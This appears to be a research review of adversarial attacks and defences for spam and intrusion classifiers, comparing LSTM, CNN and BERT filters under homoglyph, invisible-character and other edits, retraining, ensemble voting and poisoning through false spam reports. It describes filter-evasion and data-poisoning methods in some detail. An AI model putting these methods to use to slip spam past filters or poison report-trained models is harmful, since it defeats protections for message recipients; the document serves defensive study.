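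The intruder in these tests could change only packet lengths and timing. Packets could get longer but not shorter, because a shorter packet would carry less information, and delays could only increase. In most cases the intruder could alter only the packets travelling from their own side. Even so, the strongest attack disguised about 80% of malicious connections with changes that Hartl and colleagues considered acceptable. For each connection, it minimised

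d(X, X̃) + κ max(Z(X̃), δ)

X is the original connection, X̃ is the altered one, and d is the total size of the changes. Z is the network's score for "malicious" before conversion to a probability, and κ sets the weight of success relative to keeping the changes small. With δ set to −0.2, the attack kept going until the network was about 55% confident that the connection was harmless, which left a margin for random delays on the way to the victim.

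Hartl and colleagues measured robustness by the average size of the changes an attack needs on the easiest half of the connections. If the attack needs changes of 1, 2 and 4 on three connections and fails on a fourth, the score is 1.5, the average of the two smallest changes. If the attack fails on more than half of the connections, the score is infinite.

Adversarial retraining added one altered copy of every malicious connection to the training data and alternated between training the network and improving the copies. Over 50 epochs, the intruder needed steadily larger changes to disguise a connection. For most types of attack, disguising a significant number of connections soon became impossible. Accuracy stayed essentially the same.

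Recurrence by itself therefore doesn't stop adversarial retraining from working. Results from text also suggest this, since retraining on misspellings did little for BERT, which isn't recurrent. Recurrence makes attacks slower and mathematical guarantees looser, but seems to be a secondary problem.

It is less clear whether the study shows that discreteness is the main obstacle, since packet lengths and colour values are whole numbers and therefore also discrete. The more important difference is that these numbers have an order, whereas words such as "prize" do not. A packet of 101 bytes is close to one of 100, so a gradient can indicate whether to increase or decrease the length.

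The traffic task was also easier to defend because its intruder controlled two features and could only increase them, while a spammer can rewrite almost the whole message. Hartl and colleagues also found that a network given only features an intruder could not change still classified 99.3% of connections correctly on one dataset. Retraining may simply have made the LSTM rely less on length and timing, but a filter that uses only the words of an email has no comparable features to rely on instead.

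Hartl and colleagues tried three attacks on the original network but report the retrained network's robustness only against the one they used in training. A different attack might have fooled the retrained network with smaller changes. On balance, the study is good evidence that recurrence isn't the main obstacle, but weaker evidence about what the main obstacle is.

### What robustness costs on images

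Image classifiers have become more robust but less accurate on unaltered photographs. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the robust networks scored 7.6 points lower on average. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection, the gap was 8.5 points with a limit of 4/255. On text, Wang and colleagues' retrained LSTMs lost less than one point, although Dong and colleagues' BiLSTM lost six.

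According to Bartoldson and colleagues, adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack also takes nine times as much computation per step as training without it. They trained their best network on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computing power researchers add. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors they considered.

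Dong and colleagues trained their BiLSTM in about two hours on one graphics card, so text classifiers might improve if researchers used more compute to train them. Mądry and colleagues found that small image networks couldn't learn to resist PGD and gave every image the same label. The recurrent networks in text studies are also mostly small.

Increasing model size may improve robustness less on text than on images. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score the quality of an answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and inserting sentences fooled the larger models more often. None of these models appears to have had adversarial training, so the result doesn't show whether larger models would gain more from it.

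Image studies can also mislead when their attacks are weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacks made with a single large gradient step. It learned to recognise those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. They also tested their best CIFAR-10 network on photographs altered to fool an ordinary network, a kind of stored attack. It scored 86.0%, compared with 50.0% when the same seven-step attack ran directly against it. That 36-point difference is larger than the benchmark's entire improvement since 2017.

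### Where text has the advantage

Small sets of text edits are easy to check in full. If three words in a text message each have eight substitutes, there are only 729 versions, and a filter can classify all of them. Allowing each colour value in a CIFAR-10 photograph to change by one level up or down creates about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions. For very short messages and small edit budgets, checking every version can therefore give a text filter an exact guarantee, without the approximations used in interval methods.

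Software can also reverse some text edits before classification. If a spammer replaces the Latin "a" in "claim" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, software can use a table of these lookalikes, called homoglyphs, to change it back. This is especially useful because retraining on other edits transfers poorly to homoglyphs. A table can't reverse image noise, since nobody can tell from a colour value of 103 whether it was originally 100. However, a table that turned every Cyrillic letter into a Latin one would damage legitimate Russian email.

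Training with perturbed embeddings can improve accuracy on ordinary text, as Miyato and colleagues found with film reviews. FreeLB++ raised accuracy by 0.6% on AG's News. The gain may disappear when the goal is robustness, as it did in Dong and colleagues' tests on a BiLSTM.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

Some text classifiers score higher under attack than the best image networks, but the scores come from very different tests. The third column below gives the accuracy of a classifier that assigns every input to the largest class. No attack can affect this classifier, because it ignores the input.

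| Study | Permitted changes | One label for everything | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, photographs | Every colour value, by up to 8/255 | 10% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, news | Synonyms for under 25% of words | 25% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Dong and colleagues, film reviews | Synonyms from a fixed list | 50% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| Lei and colleagues, spam | Paraphrases, then up to 20% of words | 67% | 99.5% | 50.1% |

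The news classifier has the highest accuracy under attack, but subtracting the third column puts the photograph classifier slightly ahead, by 65 points to 63. The film-review classifier drops to 27 points, and the spam filter is 17 points below the useless classifier. This correction is crude, and it doesn't address the larger problem that the attackers had different powers, and nobody knows how many synonym swaps are equivalent to a pixel change of 8/255.

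Human accuracy might provide a common scale for comparing text with images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90% of the attacked photographs correctly, 15 points above the best networks. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment of the edited film reviews, about 13 points above the 79.0% that Dong and colleagues' BiLSTM scored under the same type of attack. The two gaps look similar, but the volunteers read reviews edited to fool an ordinary LSTM, not the retrained BiLSTM. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool a robust network mislead people more often. If the same holds for text, people would do worse on edits made against the retrained BiLSTM, and the 13-point gap would be smaller.

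## Tests of text-message and email filters in use

Researchers built most of the classifiers above for their own experiments. Salman and colleagues also attacked filters that people already use or can download: three phone apps and several machine-learning models shared on the site Hugging Face. They then trained seven filters of their own, including an LSTM, and retrained one of the seven on attacked messages.

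### Phone apps and online services

Salman and colleagues tested the apps by sending text messages from a newly registered SIM card and checking by hand whether each app marked them as spam. The new number had no history, so the apps had to rely on the text itself. The researchers also submitted messages to three online services that score text for spam. The table gives results for unaltered messages.

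| Filter | Type | Spam recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | Android app | 92.0% | 4.1% |
| VeroSMS | iPhone app | 76.4% | 13.0% |
| SMS Shield | iPhone app | 72.6% | 7.9% |
| Plino | Online service | 83.4% | 65.0% |
| OOPSpam | Online service | 31.3% | 0.5% |
| Spam Hunter | Online service | 14.6% | 7.9% |
| Most accurate downloaded model | Hugging Face | 90.6% | 0.6% |

The online services may have done badly because their makers designed them for email or general text. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same recall for OOPSpam, 29.7%, on 100 other spam messages. The apps did better but still missed 8% to 27% of the spam. Promotions were the largest group among the messages that at least two apps missed, at 36%.

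Salman and colleagues set aside 300 spam messages for the attacks and edited them in nine ways. Six edits are visible, such as a misspelling, an extra space or a similar word substituted for the original. The other three change the codes the computer stores for the text but leave it looking the same or nearly the same. Salman and colleagues call their results on these messages "accuracy", but every message is spam, so the figures are spam recall. They don't show whether a filter would also block more legitimate messages.

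| App | No attack | Visible edits | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% to 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% to 69.8% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% to 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

Mezo performed best of the three apps on unaltered spam, but homoglyphs removed its advantage. Among the visible edits, extra spaces reduced all three apps' performance the most.

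The paper doesn't specify which model the attack targeted when generating these messages. They were probably prepared in advance, because someone had to read every result off a phone screen, which would have made a search against the apps themselves very slow. An attack aimed at one app might therefore lower its recall further. The size of the edits is also unclear, because the paper's text allows one changed character in each spam keyword, while its formula allows only one changed word in each message.

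Salman and colleagues write that all the systems they tested were vulnerable, but they give no attack results for the online services. For seven of the downloaded models, recall under the homoglyph attack ranged from 17.6% to 70.9%. Inserting letters raised one model's recall from 78.3% to 89.0%, probably because it had learned to treat misspellings as a sign of spam, as filters trained on Enron mail seem to do.

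### Edits that readers can't see

A screen shows shapes, while a classifier receives character codes, and different codes can produce the same shapes. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this difference:

- **Invisible characters** take up no space on the screen but still reach the classifier.
- **Homoglyphs** replace a letter with one that looks the same.
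- **Reordering** stores the letters in one order and uses control characters to display them in another.
- **Deletion** adds letters together with control characters that erase them from view.

Spammers used some of these tricks before researchers studied them systematically. Boucher and colleagues mention a 2018 discussion among SpamAssassin's developers about invisible characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes phishing emails from late 2018 that used invisible characters in their web addresses to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

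Boucher and colleagues tested translation systems and several kinds of text classifier, but no spam filters. They made up to five hidden edits per text, using a search similar to a genetic algorithm to choose them. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletion cut the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, probably because it discards them before classifying the text.

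Another of their tests compared attacks with and without access to the classifier's probabilities. The classifier had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Attacks produced the label the attacker wanted up to 80.0% of the time with access to the probabilities, and up to 79.6% with access only to the chosen label. Hiding the spam score therefore seems to be a weak defence, although the result may not hold for a recurrent spam filter because the classifier tested was a transformer with three classes.

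An edit helps a spammer only if it survives delivery, so Salman and colleagues sent ten messages for each kind of edit to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and through RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and homoglyphs arrived intact. Reordering failed because the sending app corrupted the control character. Because of this, Mezo's lowest score, 31.7% on reordering, is hard to interpret. The test used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may alter messages differently.

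### An LSTM and BERT under the same attacks

The filters that Salman and colleagues trained themselves include a recurrent network and a transformer, which can be compared directly. The recurrent network, an LSTM, had two layers of 140 units and a vocabulary of 14,000 words, with an unknown token for all other words. It processed the first 50 tokens of each message. The transformer was a small version of BERT with 28.8 million parameters, which splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces in its vocabulary. The table also includes a CNN with the same vocabulary as the LSTM.

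| Edit | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 85.5% | 99.0% |
| Space inserted in a word | 49.7% | 35.9% | 94.1% |
| Letter inserted | 75.5% | 40.3% | 96.9% |
| Letter deleted | 73.7% | 40.1% | 95.2% |
| Letter replaced by a similar-looking symbol | 75.5% | 40.3% | 96.4% |
| Word replaced by a similar one | 72.7% | 41.3% | 97.2% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 76.8% | 42.6% | 95.9% |
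| Invisible characters | 72.2% | 32.1% | 94.9% |
| Homoglyphs | 72.4% | 32.1% | 41.3% |
| Reordering | 72.2% | 32.1% | 86.5% |

The LSTM's scores on the last three rows are almost identical, and the CNN's are exactly the same. The LSTM's percentages fit a set of 392 messages better than the stated 300, which would mean it caught 283, 284 and 283 messages. Most likely, all three edits turned the same words into the unknown token, so each network received nearly the same input each time. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) supports this explanation, noting that most recurrent systems split text into whole words and that text containing homoglyphs becomes a series of unrecognised tokens. The explanation is still an inference, because Salman and colleagues don't show what the networks received.

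If the inference is right, the LSTM and the CNN received the same unknown tokens, yet the LSTM caught 40 percentage points more of the spam, so tokenization alone doesn't determine how robust a filter is. The LSTM may have learned to treat unknown words as suspicious, or relied more on the words that the attack left unchanged.

Extra spaces hurt the LSTM much more than misspellings did. A misspelled word usually becomes one unknown token, but a space can split a word into shorter, ordinary words. The filter would then receive harmless words instead of an unknown token that it might have treated as suspicious.

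The LSTM did better than BERT by 31 points on homoglyphs. When BERT can build a word from pieces, it uses those pieces instead of an unknown token, and they apparently gave it little evidence of spam. However, the LSTM also blocked 2.90% of unaltered legitimate messages, compared with 0.30% for BERT. Salman and colleagues edited only spam, so the LSTM might block legitimate messages with foreign letters just as readily.

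The 300 messages don't look like a random sample of the test set. A random forest, a filter that combines many decision trees, caught 86.5% of the spam in the full test set but only 61.7% of these messages before any edits. One of the downloaded models caught 68.2% of the spam in the full set and 99.7% of these messages. Random sampling would rarely produce a difference of more than about six points. For the LSTM and BERT, the two rates are within one point of each other, so the comparison between these two models is more trustworthy than the rest of the table.

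### Retraining on two kinds of edit

Salman and colleagues retrained only BERT. They edited 10% of the spam messages in all nine ways and added the edited messages to the training data. For a second version, they used only inserted letters and invisible characters, and held out the other seven attacks.

| Edit | BERT before | Retrained on two edits | Retrained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
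| Space inserted in a word | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Letter inserted | 96.9% | 99.5% (in training) | 99.7% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Letter replaced by a similar-looking symbol | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Word replaced by a similar one | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Invisible characters | 94.9% | 98.7% (in training) | 94.6% |
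| Homoglyphs | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |
| Reordering | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |

The second version came within 2.3 points of full retraining on the five visible edits it hadn't been trained on, but was 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. Salman and colleagues conclude that retraining protects against edits of the same family but much less against edits that work differently.

The table only partly supports this, because BERT already caught at least 94% of the spam with visible edits before retraining, so there was little left to gain and the gaps were bound to be small. The two-edit version added half as much as full retraining for extra spaces (2.3 points against 4.6) and about two-thirds as much for homoglyphs (38.4 points against 58.2). By that measure, the protection carried over better to homoglyphs than to spaces, but one in five messages with homoglyphs still got through, which would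 matter more to a spammer.

Training on inserted letters and invisible characters may have led BERT to treat damaged words in general as a sign of spam, because all the edited messages in its training data were spam.

These were stored attacks, since Salman and colleagues describe no new search for attacks on the retrained networks. A spammer who tries other letters or words might therefore get more than 0.5% of messages with homoglyphs past them.

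It is also unclear whether the retraining messages came from the test set, according to the paper's description of its method, or from the training set, according to its results. The paper also reports that none of the messages for the two-edit version came from the 300, so any overlap with the test messages probably affects only full retraining.

Salman and colleagues didn't retrain the LSTM, so their results don't directly show how retraining would affect it. If all three hidden edits do become the same unknown token, retraining an LSTM on one of them might protect it against the other two. Extra spaces produce different tokens, so retraining would probably need separate examples of them.

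### The cost in blocked messages

Full retraining lowered BERT's recall on the ordinary test set slightly, from 98.94% to 98.66%, but raised its false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%. This increase, which Salman and colleagues call marginal, means that BERT blocked 41 of the 5,000 legitimate messages in their test set instead of 15.

The increase matters more when spam is rare. If a share π of all messages is spam, the share of blocked messages that are legitimate is

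FPR (1 − π) / (TPR π + FPR (1 − π))

where TPR is spam recall and FPR is the false positive rate. With 5% spam, 10,000 messages contain 500 spam and 9,500 legitimate ones. The original BERT would block about 495 spam and 29 legitimate messages, so one blocked message in 18 would be a mistake. After retraining, it would block about 493 and 78, or one mistake in seven.

The same calculation helps in judging the defence that Salman and colleagues recommend, combining several filters. They tried three rules, which count a message as spam if any filter flags it (they call this the minority rule), if most do, or if all do. Their main combination consists of the LSTM, fastText (a simple classifier that averages word vectors) and BERT retrained on two edits.

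| Filter | Recall under homoglyphs | False positive rate | Legitimate share of blocked messages, with 5% spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 41.3% | 0.30% | 5% |
| BERT, retrained on all nine edits | 99.5% | 0.82% | 14% |
| LSTM | 72.4% | 2.90% | 37% |
| Main combination, any vote | 88.6% | 2.94% | 36% |
| All seven original filters, any vote | 85.0% | 11.36% | 68% |

The combination caught 88.6% of the spam with homoglyphs, compared with 79.7% for its BERT alone. (The 88.6% is from the paper's table; the text gives 91.42%.) That is a useful gain against an edit BERT hadn't trained on. Retraining BERT on the edit gave better results with far fewer mistakes, but the defender has to know about the edit first.

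The LSTM accounts for much of the any-vote rule's gain in detection and nearly all of its false positives. In a version with the original BERT, the rule caught 83.4% of the homoglyph messages. BERT and fastText individually caught 41.3% and 33.4%, so together they could have caught at most 74.7%, and the LSTM must have caught at least 8.7% that both missed. The LSTM alone has a false positive rate of 2.90%, while the paper gives 2.86% for this version. An any-vote rule can't have a lower false positive rate than one of its classifiers on the same run, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

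For bank alerts and login codes, where blocking a legitimate message does the most harm, Salman and colleagues recommend blocking a message only when most or all of the filters classify it as spam. They report no false positive rates for these rules, but the individual filters' rates give an upper limit. Any two of the three original filters must include BERT or fastText, whose rates are 0.30% and 0.34%, so a majority can block at most 0.64% of legitimate messages. However, a majority of the original three caught only 45.4% of the spam with homoglyphs, and all three agreed on only 18.4%.

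### Learning from reported spam

Li and colleagues ran an earlier retraining experiment on text messages. They collected 76,577 spam messages that people had reported on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023, and trained a multilingual version of BERT on these and two older collections. They then attacked 250 spam messages in 14 languages with the hidden edits from Boucher and colleagues, making at most five edits per message.

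Deletion characters worked best, getting 20.0% of the messages past the filter. Invisible characters had no effect. The attacks worked on English and Spanish messages but never on Chinese or Indonesian ones. Li and colleagues then attacked a separate 5% of their spam, added the 1,125 messages that got past the filter to the training data and retrained it. The success rate of deletion characters fell from 20.0% to 4.8%, or from 50 messages to 12.

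Both the problem and the gain from retraining are smaller than Salman and colleagues found with homoglyphs, but this filter was unusually inclined to call messages spam. When Li and colleagues added ordinary tweets to the legitimate test messages, it labelled 70.8% of the legitimate texts as spam. It is difficult to make such a filter label anything as legitimate, so the attack might have done more damage to a more balanced one. Li and colleagues also don't say in the main text whether they ran the attack again on the retrained filter. Deletion was the strongest attack, but Salman and colleagues didn't check whether it survives delivery. According to Boucher and colleagues, deletion is harder to use in practice because most systems don't copy deleted text.

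Filters need retraining even without deliberate attacks, because spam changes. Li and colleagues trained a transformer on the UCI collection from 2012. Its recall was 99.0% at first but less than 80% on spam from 2018 to 2023, a loss about as large as the one most misspellings caused in the LSTM. The BERT filter that Salman and colleagues trained on newer data caught 910 of 913 fraudulent messages from a separate collection published in 2024. Most of these messages resembled spam in its training data, so the test was fairly easy.

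Retraining on reported messages lets attackers influence what the filter learns, because anyone can submit a report. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who report harmless messages containing a company's name as spam, so that the filter learns to block genuine messages that mention the company. When such reports made up 1% of the spam data, the filter blocked up to 54% of harmless test messages containing the name. Its overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss the attack. Li and colleagues suggest checking reports against a list of well-known names before training on them.

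### Cleaning the text first

Many hidden edits are reversible, so a filter can remove them instead of learning to recognise them. Boucher and colleagues tried converting the text to an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, which gives the classifier roughly what a person would see. In a test on a translation system, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used homoglyphs. The conversion also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

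Simpler rules can handle most of these edits. Before the text reaches the classifier, a program can delete invisible characters, put reordered letters in the order they appear on screen, and apply deletions. However, some legitimate text, including many emoji, needs invisible characters, so a filter may need to keep them in certain places.

Homoglyphs, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", are harder to handle. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, defines ways to normalise text, but these merge different codes for essentially the same character, such as an accented letter stored as one code or two, and leave the Cyrillic letter unchanged. The three word-counting filters that Salman and colleagues trained used Unicode normalisation to strip accents, and still caught at most 13.3% of spam with homoglyphs.

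The Unicode Consortium publishes tables for reversing homoglyphs, although Boucher and colleagues call compiling a complete table daunting, since Unicode had 143,859 characters when they wrote. A filter could apply such a table only to words that mix alphabets, which would leave most ordinary Russian words unchanged. Salman and colleagues didn't try this before passing text to BERT. Without any retraining, it might have recovered much of the 58 points that BERT lost to homoglyphs.

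Like spelling correction, cleaning removes evidence of tampering. A filter could keep that evidence by passing the classifier both the cleaned text and a count of the characters it replaced.

Google (2023) replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers with a system called RETVec. RETVec builds a word's vector from its characters and has no fixed vocabulary, so a misspelled word doesn't become an unknown token. Google trained it on altered copies of words using metric learning, which gives similar items similar vectors. The alterations include insertions, deletions, typing errors, homoglyphs and digits in place of letters, according to Google's documentation as cited in TechRadar's *Google unveils new next generation security system*. Training on altered words resembles adversarial retraining, but Google's announcement doesn't describe a search for the edits that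 do the most damage.

Google reports that the change raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the use of its specialised processors by 83%. The company doesn't give the earlier rates. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so if 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam that Google counted. Gmail as a whole presumably blocks more, so the figure probably covers only one part of its defences or an especially difficult group of messages.

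The fall in false positives is encouraging because retraining BERT on attacked text messages increased them. But Google compared two versions of a working filter without a controlled attack, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from resistance to edits and how much from a better model overall.

### Recurrent filters today

Gmail's classifier was a transformer when Google announced RETVec. Transformers also dominate openly shared SMS filters. Salman and colleagues downloaded 33 of these from Hugging Face, and most are named after BERT or one of its relatives. Only one is named as an LSTM, and it failed to load because its file format was outdated. This is a sample of shared models rather than of filters in service. Salman and colleagues don't identify the models inside the three phone apps, and some of those models could be recurrent.

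Neither Salman and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested spam that a language model had rewritten. Such a message can have correct spelling and ordinary characters, so cleaning the text would change nothing, and a filter that had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam would find few of them. Retraining on misspellings and homoglyphs would therefore probably help little. The closest test of a recurrent filter, by Hotoğlu and colleagues, used new emails written by GPT-3.5 rather than rewritten spam.
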